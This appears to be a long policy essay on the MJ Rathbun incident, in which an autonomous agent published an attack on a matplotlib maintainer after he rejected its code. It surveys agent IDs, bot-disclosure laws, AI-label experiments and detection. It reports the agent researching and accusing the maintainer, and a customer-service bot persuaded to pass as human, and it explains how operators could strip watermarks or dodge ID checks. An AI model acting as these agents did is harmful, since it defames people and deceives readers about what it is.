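Shambaugh could have moved faster by publishing clues he had found that narrowed down the operator's location and demographic group. He decided not to because he did not think "a witch hunt is productive". His caution was reasonable, since such clues fit many people and an angry crowd can settle on the wrong one. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly identified a missing student as a suspect, and his family received a lot of abuse. A wrong guess about who operated MJ Rathbun could have led people to attack another innocent person, as the agent had attacked Shambaugh.

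Because he kept the clues private, the operator also faced no public consequences. He could still give the clues to a lawyer, who could use them to decide which state to sue in and which companies to subpoena. A judge could order that only the lawyers learn the operator's name until the case had survived its first challenge.

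## Would agent IDs make operators traceable?

Shambaugh called for rules on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them. He argued that the safeguards large AI companies build into their chatbots are not enough because they don't cover open models running on people's own computers.

An agent ID is a technical credential that would mark an agent and link it to someone responsible for it. Car number plates serve a similar purpose. Passers-by can't tell from a plate who owns the car, but the police can look it up. If MJ Rathbun had carried an agent ID, Shambaugh's lawyer might have needed only one company's records to find the operator, instead of tracing email and internet addresses through several companies before they deleted their logs.

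### What an ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as containing an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one "instance" of an AI system. An instance is roughly one user's session with its own history, so two people using the same model would be using instances with different IDs. The paper suggests three attributes for a first version: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

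Their scam example shows why the links between agents matter. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents that run on several companies' systems. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID. After victims complain, investigators obtain a warrant for the AI companies' logs and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

The suggested attributes don't include the user's name, and Chan and colleagues think attaching a user identifier may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings. In the scam example, investigators get the name from the AI companies' account records. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent themselves, so no AI company had an account for the agent as a whole.

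*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats naming the person or company behind an agent as a separate task, called identity binding. Somebody checks the person's or company's legal identity, then links it to the agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, much as broadband companies do with their customers' details.

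### One design, step by step

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, offer a more concrete design. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". For an agent that wanted to publish on GitHub, it might work like this:

1. **The operator logs in.** They sign in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. The provider issues a signed token with information about the operator.
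2. **The operator registers the agent.** The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits. If a company creates agents for its customers, it could do this automatically.
3. **The operator signs a delegation token.** This refers to the other two tokens, authorises the agent to act for the operator, and sets an expiry date. It can also limit what the agent may do, for instance by letting it open pull requests but not publish web pages.
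4. **The agent presents the tokens to GitHub** when it asks to do something.
5. **GitHub checks them.** It confirms that the signatures are valid, that the delegation token matches the other two and hasn't expired, and that it covers the request. GitHub could then store a copy alongside whatever the agent publishes.
6. **Someone looks up the operator after harm.** South and colleagues concentrate on the checks before an action, but the OpenID provider could serve as the intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe. A court would order GitHub to hand over the stored tokens and the provider to identify the person behind them.

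The first step is the weakest because South and colleagues allow the operator's identity to be as little as an email account, though they also mention stronger forms of digital identity. GitHub already required the owner of a machine account to give a valid email address. The tokens reliably link the post to an account, but that account may be in a false name unless the provider has checked something like a passport.

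The delegation token would also be evidence of what the operator had allowed. MJ Rathbun's operator admits letting the agent publish without approval, but only in an anonymous statement. A signed token would prove the permission, though not whether the operator had ordered this particular attack. Requiring approval for every post could lead to what South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent "you respond, dont ask me", would probably have approved posts this way.

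### Signed web requests

Engineers are building something narrower. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a way for bots to sign their requests to websites. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works at Google. They wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

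The agent holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. When it sends a request to a website, it signs the request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then recognise the agent on later visits, limit its activity or block it.

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature does not show "who operates the Agent", and an agent can abandon its address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest bots whose operators want websites to recognise them. They also warn that a key tied to one individual would let websites track that person, and they prefer keys that represent a company or a role.

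A signature can still identify a company. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way in 2025. If the agents that filled the German wiki had signed their requests, and the wiki had kept the signatures, researchers would not have had to infer OpenAI's involvement from file names and the timing of visits. OpenAI could then have used its own records to work out who had set the task. For an agent on a hobbyist's computer, the address might lead only to a website registered under a false name.

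IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, the working group's charter, set April 2026 as the target for sending the standard's main specifications for approval, but the protocol was still a working draft on 1 September. Minutes from an IETF (2025) meeting in Montreal record that several engineers had objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. The draft mentions a couple of public implementations, so the software exists, but this does not show how many agents sign their requests or how many sites check the signatures.

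### Work at NIST and other bodies

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists at least eight organisations working on AI standards and finds less duplication between W3C and the IETF than people might expect. An agent has no face or fingerprint to check, so the dominant approach, according to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), is to treat it as a running program and use cryptography to tie it to a person or organisation. A company can do this easily for its own agents because it already knows its staff.

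Payment companies also have a strong reason to identify agents, because a merchant can lose money on a bad sale. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a record of what the agent may buy, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that identity organisations such as GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, are working on trust and human approval for agents. These measures would not automatically cover MJ Rathbun's blog, because publishing on GitHub Pages is free and involves no merchant.

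The main US government effort is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards could identify agents, limit their access and link their actions to people. The project would cover agents that organisations use internally. Its first phase would exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", which is what MJ Rathbun was to matplotlib. Booth and colleagues allow that later phases could cover agents that are public-facing or run by individuals.

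The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published the second post in a NIST series on the subject. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge, still listed the work as soliciting comments, with a project description yet to come. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI.)

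The planned result is a practice guide. The law firm Pillsbury points out that NIST's work on agents is not binding regulation, but it often influences regulators and purchasing rules. Neither has much effect on a hobbyist. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government doesn't have a unified system for its own agents either.

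*Law at the Speed of AI*, a November 2026 paper, tentatively concludes that existing protocols and products do not close the "legal attribution gap". That seems right for agents like MJ Rathbun, because the systems closest to being used identify agents whose owners already want them to be recognised.

### Proving that a user is human

A website that can't recognise agents could instead ask its users to prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this without revealing names. An issuer, such as a government office, confirms that an applicant is a real person and gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track the holder.

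A personhood credential would not help Shambaugh sue anyone, because its purpose is to keep the holder's name hidden. But it could make a ban effective. If GitHub required one for each account and banned MJ Rathbun's operator, the operator could not use the same credential to open a new account under another name. They might get a second credential from a different issuer, if GitHub accepted more than one.

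The credential also can't show who is using an account after sign-up. An operator could prove that they are human and then hand the account to an agent. South and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of credential, so that sites reserved for humans could also admit agents authorised by verified people.

### Where someone could have stopped MJ Rathbun

MJ Rathbun ran on its operator's own machine and used ordinary accounts. In 2024, Chan and colleagues did not work out how such agents would get IDs, but they suggested a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates websites use for secure connections. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web domain, not who they are. An agent ID service that checked no more than that would leave the operator anonymous.

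Nobody could have demanded a credential when the operator installed OpenClaw, because it is free software with no central server. The model providers could have asked for one when the operator connected OpenClaw to their models, but the operator used several providers and could have avoided them all by running a downloaded model.

GitHub was the first company with control over publication, and it could have demanded a credential when the operator opened the agent's account. Its terms already required a human to take responsibility for a machine account, so it would only have had to check that person's identity properly. An operator could avoid the check by signing up for an ordinary personal account.

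Signed web requests would probably have made no difference when the agent published the attack, because the IETF working group's charter excludes interfaces meant for programs rather than people, and GitHub's command-line tool uses one. A website could have asked for a signature earlier, while the agent was researching Shambaugh.

MJ Rathbun was open about being an AI, so GitHub or matplotlib's maintainers could also have demanded a credential when it opened its pull request. That would work only until operators learned to have their agents pose as humans.

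IDs are more useful against careless operators than malicious ones. We can't know whether this operator would have registered. Someone who wanted to help scientific software projects, as the operator says they did, might have registered if it took a few minutes, and would have had more reason to read the blog with their real name on file. If the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh considers less likely, they would probably have given false details or gone elsewhere.

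Even if GitHub had verified the operator, Shambaugh might not have met the courts' test for unmasking an anonymous speaker. But GitHub could have acted without a court and barred the operator from opening another account.

### Refusing agents without IDs

People who intend harm are unlikely to register their agents. An agent without an ID can look like any other visitor, so it is harder to spot than a car without plates. This complicates the usual proposal that websites refuse service to unregistered agents. Meunier and Major write that an unsigned request gives a website no information about the sender, including whether it is automated. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, tend to be unreliable, according to Chan and colleagues. A site that wanted to exclude every unregistered agent might therefore have to check every human as well.

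Chan and colleagues did not want to go that far in *IDs for AI Systems*. They recommended limited experiments in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps with stricter limits on how much they could do. They thought IDs were most justified where agents make large payments or contact people. MJ Rathbun's comment to matplotlib's developers arguably counts as contacting people, but a limit on volume would not have stopped it, because the agent needed only one post and one link.

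A compulsory government register of agents would have the same problem. Officials could punish unregistered operators after finding them, but the register wouldn't help officials find them. It would work only if large hosts and model providers had to check it, and even then an operator could avoid the check by using a downloaded model and a foreign host.

Checks at the largest sites would still make an attack harder to spread. Matplotlib's developers saw this one because the agent linked to it from their project page. If GitHub had refused the account, the operator could have put the same blog on another host, but the agent would have found it much harder to get anyone to read it.

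### Lent and stolen IDs

An operator could also use someone else's ID. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend theirs, because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. A court can still trace a lent ID to a real person and question them about the borrower. Chan and colleagues also think it would be difficult to stop a person with an ID from obtaining something for someone without one, like an adult who buys alcohol for a minor. For example, a registered person could open a hosting account and hand it to an unregistered operator.

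Theft is more serious, because a stolen ID could make an innocent person look responsible for an attack. Chan and colleagues note that the victim may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong, and they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. Under Meunier and Major's protocol, the owner can remove a stolen key from the address where it is published, but a website may go on accepting the key until the site refreshes its saved copy.

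*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stronger link between operator and agent. The operator would confirm their identity biometrically, a blockchain would store the agent's identity records, and a cryptographic proof would show that nobody had replaced the agent's code or changed its configuration. This would make an ID harder to steal, but someone willing to lend theirs could still pass the biometric check. The scheme might also work poorly with OpenClaw. If the soul document counted as part of the configuration, an agent that edited its own personality would fail the cryptographic check or need a new registration each time.

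The company issuing the IDs also has to check operators properly. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research from 2009 found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. An ID company that depended on operators' fees would have a similar incentive to approve almost anyone.

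### Surveillance and anonymous contributors

An ID system could compromise the privacy of far more people than it helps catch. In South and colleagues' design, the OpenID provider handles every login, so it could record which services each agent uses and build a detailed picture of the agent's operator. Chan and colleagues warn that hackers could steal a database linking agents to users, and that overreaching governments could force companies to identify the users of particular systems.

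Sealing the operator's identity would reduce these risks. GitHub would see only a pseudonym, and the intermediary would release the name only if a court ordered it to. South and colleagues suggest giving each website a different pseudonym, so that websites can't easily compare records. They also describe verifiable credentials, signed digital documents that let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing the rest. GitHub could use one to confirm that a verified person was responsible for an agent without learning who that person was.

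Keeping an operator's name sealed would depend on the courts and the company protecting it. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions. The safest choice would be to keep the tests that American courts already apply before unmasking anonymous speakers. A plaintiff would need as strong a case as before, but after passing the test could go straight to one reliable record. That would help most where the claim is strong but the search for the operator might otherwise fail.

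Some people would avoid even a sealed system, perhaps because they don't trust an intermediary to protect their names. Chan and colleagues accept that the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas, and that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. Many open-source programmers also work under pseudonyms, and a project that required identity checks could lose their help.

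A host could limit the damage by requiring a sealed identity only before an account puts up a public website, while still letting people submit code under pseudonyms. This rule would have covered MJ Rathbun's blog without GitHub having to work out whether the account belonged to an agent. It would also require an identity check from every student who wanted a free home page.

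## Does it help to tell people that a bot is speaking?

A bot disclosure is a notice to readers or hosts that an account is automated or that an AI wrote a text. It is much easier for an operator to provide than an agent ID, because nobody has to prove who they are and one line on a profile page may be enough. Lawmakers have also made more progress on disclosure. California's bot law took effect in July 2019, and a broader European rule has applied since August 2026.

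Disclosure might make readers more sceptical, help a website apply its rules on automated accounts, or lead the victim of a harmful post to whoever is in charge of the bot. A label can do one of these without doing the others. MJ Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent, and Shambaugh cited that when he closed the pull request under matplotlib's rule. But some readers still took the agent's side, and nobody could find the operator.

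### California's narrow bot law

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* restricts the use of bots to communicate with people in California online. It applies only if the person using the bot intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message, and is trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Section 17940 of the same code defines a bot as an automated account on which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.

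MJ Rathbun's account probably meets that definition, since software did almost everything on it. But the law would not have covered the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent was open about being an AI. Even if it had pretended to be human, the law would not have applied, because the dispute was about a code review and the agent wasn't selling anything or asking for votes.

An agent that posed as a local resident and accused a council candidate of taking bribes would come much closer to violating this section. Its operator could still deny intending to mislead anyone, as MJ Rathbun's operator denied reading the post. Disclosing the bot protects an operator from liability under this section, but not from a defamation claim.

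According to *I Am Robot* (2019), a guide to the act by the law firm Perkins Coie, people deceived by a bot can't sue under the act themselves. California's Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but there is no well-known case of anyone enforcing the act.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have removed the condition about sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it identified itself when it first contacted a person, answered truthfully if asked, and didn't otherwise mislead people about what it was. Public lawyers, from the Attorney General down to city prosecutors, could have sought $1,000 per violation. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, and the section's published history lists no change since the Legislature enacted it in 2018.

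It is unclear whether the bill would have covered MJ Rathbun, because the amended version applied only to bots that a reasonable person could believe were human. MJ Rathbun had a person's name and a zoologist's portrait, so someone who saw only its GitHub comments might have thought it was human, but anyone who visited its website would not have. If the bill had applied, the operator could have complied by having the agent add a sentence identifying itself as a bot to its first comment to each person, and the bill would still not have prohibited the attack.

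The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 410* (2025) concedes that "bad actors likely would not disclose". Its staff argued that honest operators' disclosures would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. That is plausible for phone scams, where a suspicious person can hang up. Such caution helps the subject of a blog post less, because the post's readers are the ones who need to be suspicious.

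California passed related laws in 2026. FKKS's *California Legislation* (2026), another law firm's summary, covers one that requires businesses with over $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. A second law extends the state's AI Transparency Act to smaller AI systems and focuses on disclosures embedded in the content. That act's disclosure rules, as enacted in 2024, covered images, video and audio but not text. Neither law seems likely to affect a hobbyist's blogging agent.

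### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the act's deadlines for high-risk systems, but the law firm Cobalt says Article 50 still applied from 2 August. Providers whose systems were already on the market got until 2 December to comply, but only with the duty to add machine-readable marks to AI output.

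MJ Rathbun's post went up almost six months before the EU's labelling rule took effect on 2 August. The rule doesn't require anyone to label material published before that date, though the law firm William Fry notes that AI text published since then needs a label even if the AI generated it earlier.

If an agent published a similar post now, Article 50 could impose duties on the AI system's provider and its "deployer", the act's term for a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. MJ Rathbun's operator would be the obvious candidate for deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these duties, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

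Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission includes coding agents and social-media bots among such systems, and MJ Rathbun's exchange with matplotlib's developers looks like this kind of interaction. The Commission also says that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a provider can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

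Shambaugh lacked the name of the person behind the agent. But the act itself mentions only telling people that they are interacting with an AI, so a provider could argue in court that the European Commission has added a duty that isn't there. The act also makes an exception where the AI's nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and the provider of a plainly artificial agent might argue that this frees it from naming anyone. The Commission wants the exception read narrowly, according to its question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Even if an agent did have to give a name, its operator could supply a false one.

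It isn't clear who MJ Rathbun's provider would be, either. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves. OpenClaw does nothing until an operator connects a model, so its developers could argue that they supply a component. The operator might then be the provider, because they assembled a working agent and put it into service. The Commission's example of such a provider is a company or public authority with an in-house chatbot, and it is uncertain whether regulators would treat a hobbyist the same way.

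The deployer has a separate duty to label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission counts scientific and cultural developments that may be a subject of public debate among these matters. MJ Rathbun's post might therefore qualify, because its argument was about whether scientific software projects should accept AI contributions. A post about a private person's marriage probably would not. The duty is thus least likely to cover purely personal attacks, whose targets may have no public platform to reply from.

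A larger gap is that people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity" have no duties as deployers. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. MJ Rathbun's operator described a personal experiment, so would probably be exempt too. A freelance consultant whose agent blogged to attract clients would not be exempt.

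Deployers who are covered can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A grammar check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and any substantive change by an AI afterwards cancels the exception. Readers should also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them. These steps would help the subject of a post far more than a label would, because somebody would have checked the accusations and taken responsibility for them by name, but the operator can choose the label instead.

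Hosts like GitHub don't count as deployers when they only carry other people's text, although the European Commission encourages them to preserve labels and marks. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 50 had applied for only four months by early December 2026, so there was little enforcement to judge it by.

### What labels did in experiments

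These laws would help readers most if a label made them less likely to believe a false claim. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In July 2024 they recruited Americans online and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all four messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors.

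Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. The AI label made almost no difference, with support an estimated 0.11 points higher than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label could still have a small effect, but even a 1.73-point reduction would be less than a fifth of the messages' average effect. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

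Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.82 points compared with the human label, a difference just short of statistical significance. The only clear difference was among older participants, whose views moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human one.

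Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human, particularly a human expert. In another, people liked AI-written vaccine messages less when they were attributed to an AI rather than to an authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In a third, disclosure made the source seem less competent but didn't change what people thought of the advice or whether they meant to use it.

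Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies compare. An AI may well look worse than a respected health agency, but a disclosure law would add a label to text that previously had none, so Gallegos and colleagues rightly treat labeled versus unlabeled text as the more relevant comparison. It also matters whether researchers ask people to rate a message or measure whether it changed their minds, since someone can dislike a source and still accept its argument.

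AI labels may affect how people judge headlines more than how they judge arguments. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

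Altay and Gilardi also varied the explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. They found that people distrusted headlines with this label because they assumed an AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. That assumption would be wrong about a reporter who used a chatbot to shorten a sentence, but correct about MJ Rathbun if its operator's account is true. A label stating that no human had read the post before publication might be more useful than one that mentions only AI. The label in the Gallegos experiment, by contrast, described the model as an expert.

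Labels can also affect text that doesn't have one. In the group that saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many people already suspect that unlabelled text comes from an AI, so a label gives them less new information than lawmakers might expect. If labels became common, however, readers might start to assume that unlabelled text was human. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that putting fact-checking warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. If AI labels work the same way, honest operators' labels would make a dishonest operator's unlabelled attack more believable.

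### Accusations against a named person

None of these researchers set out to test what an AI label does to an accusation against a private individual. Readers usually can't judge an accusation by reasoning alone, as they can a policy argument. They can weigh the reasons for paying student athletes, but to decide whether a maintainer faked his benchmarks, they have to trust somebody's evidence. A label might therefore reduce belief in an accusation more than Gallegos and colleagues found for policy messages. The results for headlines, which also give readers little to assess, fit that idea.

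An attack can include real evidence, though, as MJ Rathbun's did when it quoted accurate figures for the two speed-ups. An accusation can also do harm without convincing anyone. An employer with 50 good applicants might reject the one accused of misconduct on a blog, even while thinking the accusation is probably false. If a bot label lowered the employer's belief in the accusation from 40% to 30%, the employer would still reject that applicant.

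The experiments also bear on the disclaimers that helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Gallegos and colleagues found that people can be persuaded by a text even when they know an AI wrote it. If an operator argued that nobody would take a labelled bot seriously, this finding would contradict that claim, at least for policy arguments.

### The readers who sided with the agent

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his post or the GitHub discussion. He attributed this to the quality of the agent's writing and to how much more work it takes to check a claim than to make one.

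The estimate is one target's impression. He didn't count the comments or explain how he found them. People who dislike strict maintainers may have been more likely to comment, and some commenters may have been bots. The difference between the two kinds of link could also reflect who shared them, since someone who already agreed with the agent would naturally link to its version.

Still, it is evidence that disclosure alone didn't protect him. The agent complained that matplotlib had rejected it for being an AI, so anyone who read the post knew that an AI had supposedly written it. Readers who followed the other links knew that too, but they also had Shambaugh's explanation. If the pattern he noticed was real, readers' hearing his side helped him more than their knowing that the author was a bot. A host could therefore place the subject's reply next to a disputed post, so that it reaches people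 who would never have searched for it.

Some of the agent's supporters also had reasons that a label couldn't affect. One reader of Shambaugh's post knew that the agent was an AI and thought it had a point. The reader argued that a human would have been just as annoyed to have the work rejected, and wrote of such agents, "I actually consider them a victim."

Another comment on the same page shows a different effect of disclosure. It supported Shambaugh and came from an account that introduced itself as an OpenClaw agent called Ember. One person replied that nobody would read AI-generated "slop", while another answered that they had read it and found some value in it. On the open web, a label might work mainly by making people skip the text. The Gallegos experiment couldn't measure this because participants had to read the message whatever its label said. Such an effect would help against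 an attack nobody has shared yet, but it would help less once a post is notorious, because people then read it out of curiosity.

### Why operators have a reason to hide a bot

A disclosure rule also has to overcome the operator's interest in hiding that a bot is speaking. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019) showed this before today's language models existed. Participants played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. Their partner was either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which.

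The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed they were playing with a human. Participants who knew they were playing with a bot did not get over their initial prejudice, even though the bot kept cooperating. An operator who wants cooperation from strangers therefore loses this advantage by disclosing the bot.

The maintainers closed MJ Rathbun's pull request because its website disclosed that it was an AI agent. A project that turns away declared agents needs disclosure to apply its rule, but the rule also rewards operators who hide their agents. The next operator could delete the line about AI from the website, and the maintainers might then have to judge the code without knowing who or what wrote it, as MJ Rathbun had demanded.

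An operator might also leave the label on but tell the agent to ignore it in conversation. The committee analysis of AB 410 describes a customer-service bot from Bland AI. It was instructed to disclose that it was an AI, but a user easily persuaded it to pass as human in a mock call from a dermatology office. A rule for operators therefore works only if the model follows the operator's instructions even when someone else asks it to lie.

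Humans can also falsely label themselves as bots, as some do on Moltbook. A person who wants to defame someone could use a bot label to blame the machine if anyone traces the account to them. A court should treat the label as a claim by whoever controls the account and ask for evidence of how the post came about.

### Detecting bots that don't disclose

If operators won't disclose their agents, hosts and readers may struggle to detect them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a study of 1,000 participants in which most couldn't tell real people's social media posts from a bot's. Major sites also failed to detect or remove bots that researchers had built using AI models. Estimates of the share of Twitter accounts that were bots in 2022 vary too widely to be much use, from 25% to 68%.

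Early AI-text detectors performed poorly. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61% of these essays as AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people often write that way in a second language.

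Some commercial detectors have since become much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found error rates close to zero for Pangram, which researchers later used on the RubyGems packages. But this accuracy may not last, because developers keep changing how models write and some operators will test their text against detectors before publishing it.

A low error rate can still produce many false accusations when agents are rare. Suppose that people publish 100,000 posts on a site and agents publish 1,000. A detector that catches every agent post but wrongly flags 1% of the human posts would flag 2,000 posts, half of them written by people. If the site deleted every flagged post, it would lose those 1,000 human posts, and most of the agent posts it deleted would probably have been harmless.

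Detectors also can't tell whether a person reviewed the text. They may give the same result for an unsupervised agent as for a volunteer who writes in a second language and asks ChatGPT to correct their English. A host that wants to stop unsupervised publishing can learn more from an account's behaviour. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of continuous activity were better evidence of how the account worked than the style of any single post. But an agent that has been active that long may already have published an attack, as MJ Rathbun had.

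Watermarks avoid some of these problems because the model's provider adds them deliberately. One method slightly changes how the model chooses between words that would fit almost equally well, so that its choices follow a secret statistical pattern. Readers won't notice the pattern, but software with the right key can find it. This is one way to meet Article 50's requirement for machine-readable marks on AI text, though the European Commission exempts source code.

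A watermark doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it is fragile. A very short post may not have enough words to show the pattern, and translating or thoroughly rewriting a text can erase it. An operator could use a second model, one without a watermark, to reword everything the agent writes. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off. If an employer's AI system summarised MJ Rathbun's post, the summary would be new text without the original's watermark, and it might not mention that a bot had made the accusation.

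### From a label to a responsible person

None of this identifies an operator who wants to stay hidden. A prominent bot label could even worsen the problem that *No One to Blame* describes, by encouraging readers to blame the agent, the only party they can see.

A disclosure would be more useful if it included a working way to contact a human. The operator could use an address that conceals their name. Shambaugh could then have asked for the post's removal on the first day, when few people had read it. An operator who ignored him would have found it harder to claim later that they hadn't known. The agent might answer the messages itself, as it answered comments on GitHub, so the host would need to check that a person was reading them. An operator who meant to cause harm would ignore the requests.

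The EU's Article 50 only requires that AI-written text be detectable as such, but a watermark could also show which provider's model wrote the text if each provider used its own secret key. With a match, a plaintiff wouldn't have to ask every large provider to search its logs. Providers would have to check disputed posts on request or give the keys to someone trustworthy, because anyone with a key could learn how to remove or forge the watermark.

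## How open-source projects have handled AI contributions and hostile agents

Open-source projects accept work from strangers, so their maintainers needed rules for AI agents before most lawmakers did. Many of their rules make a human contributor responsible for the work, much as the law tends to hold an operator responsible for an agent. If nobody takes responsibility, maintainers can't issue subpoenas, but they can refuse the code, ban the account and report it to GitHub. Those steps don't by themselves take down a blog post.

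### Minutes to write, hours to review

An agent can write a small change and open a pull request within minutes. The reviewer has to work out what the change does, test it, consider whether it will cause trouble later, and explain any refusal. On GitHub's blog, Cabunoc Mayes describes maintainers who ask about a plausible-looking change and get no answer, or who realise they have spent an afternoon "debugging someone's LLM chat session".

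Contributing to an open-source project used to take enough effort to deter most people who had no real interest in it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, published in February 2026, argues that AI has removed much of that effort without making contributions any easier to review. The title refers to 1993, when newcomers began arriving on the discussion network Usenet all year round instead of mainly in September, with the new students.

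Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Those figures cover accepted work of every kind, so they reflect GitHub's overall activity and don't measure how much junk volunteers receive.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had renamed or labelled as "slop", the usual word for low-quality AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. Of these, 13 were opened in September 2025, 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May. The counts for June and July were almost as high as May's.

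The true numbers must be much higher, because the count leaves out bad requests that maintainers closed without marking. Some of the growth may come from more maintainers adopting the label, and two projects supplied 42% of the requests. The study is more useful for describing the typical case. The median request added 33 lines of code, and the median author had opened only one of the marked requests. Maintainers are therefore mostly dealing with small changes from many different people (1,074 in this sample), so banning people one at a time won't achieve much.

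### How often projects accept agents' code

Researchers have much more data on agents' pull requests in general. AIDev, the largest collection in common use, contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, according to *VeeReview* (2026). *VeeReview* also cites a finding by Abujadallah and colleagues that projects rejected 46.41% of the agent-proposed fixes in AIDev.

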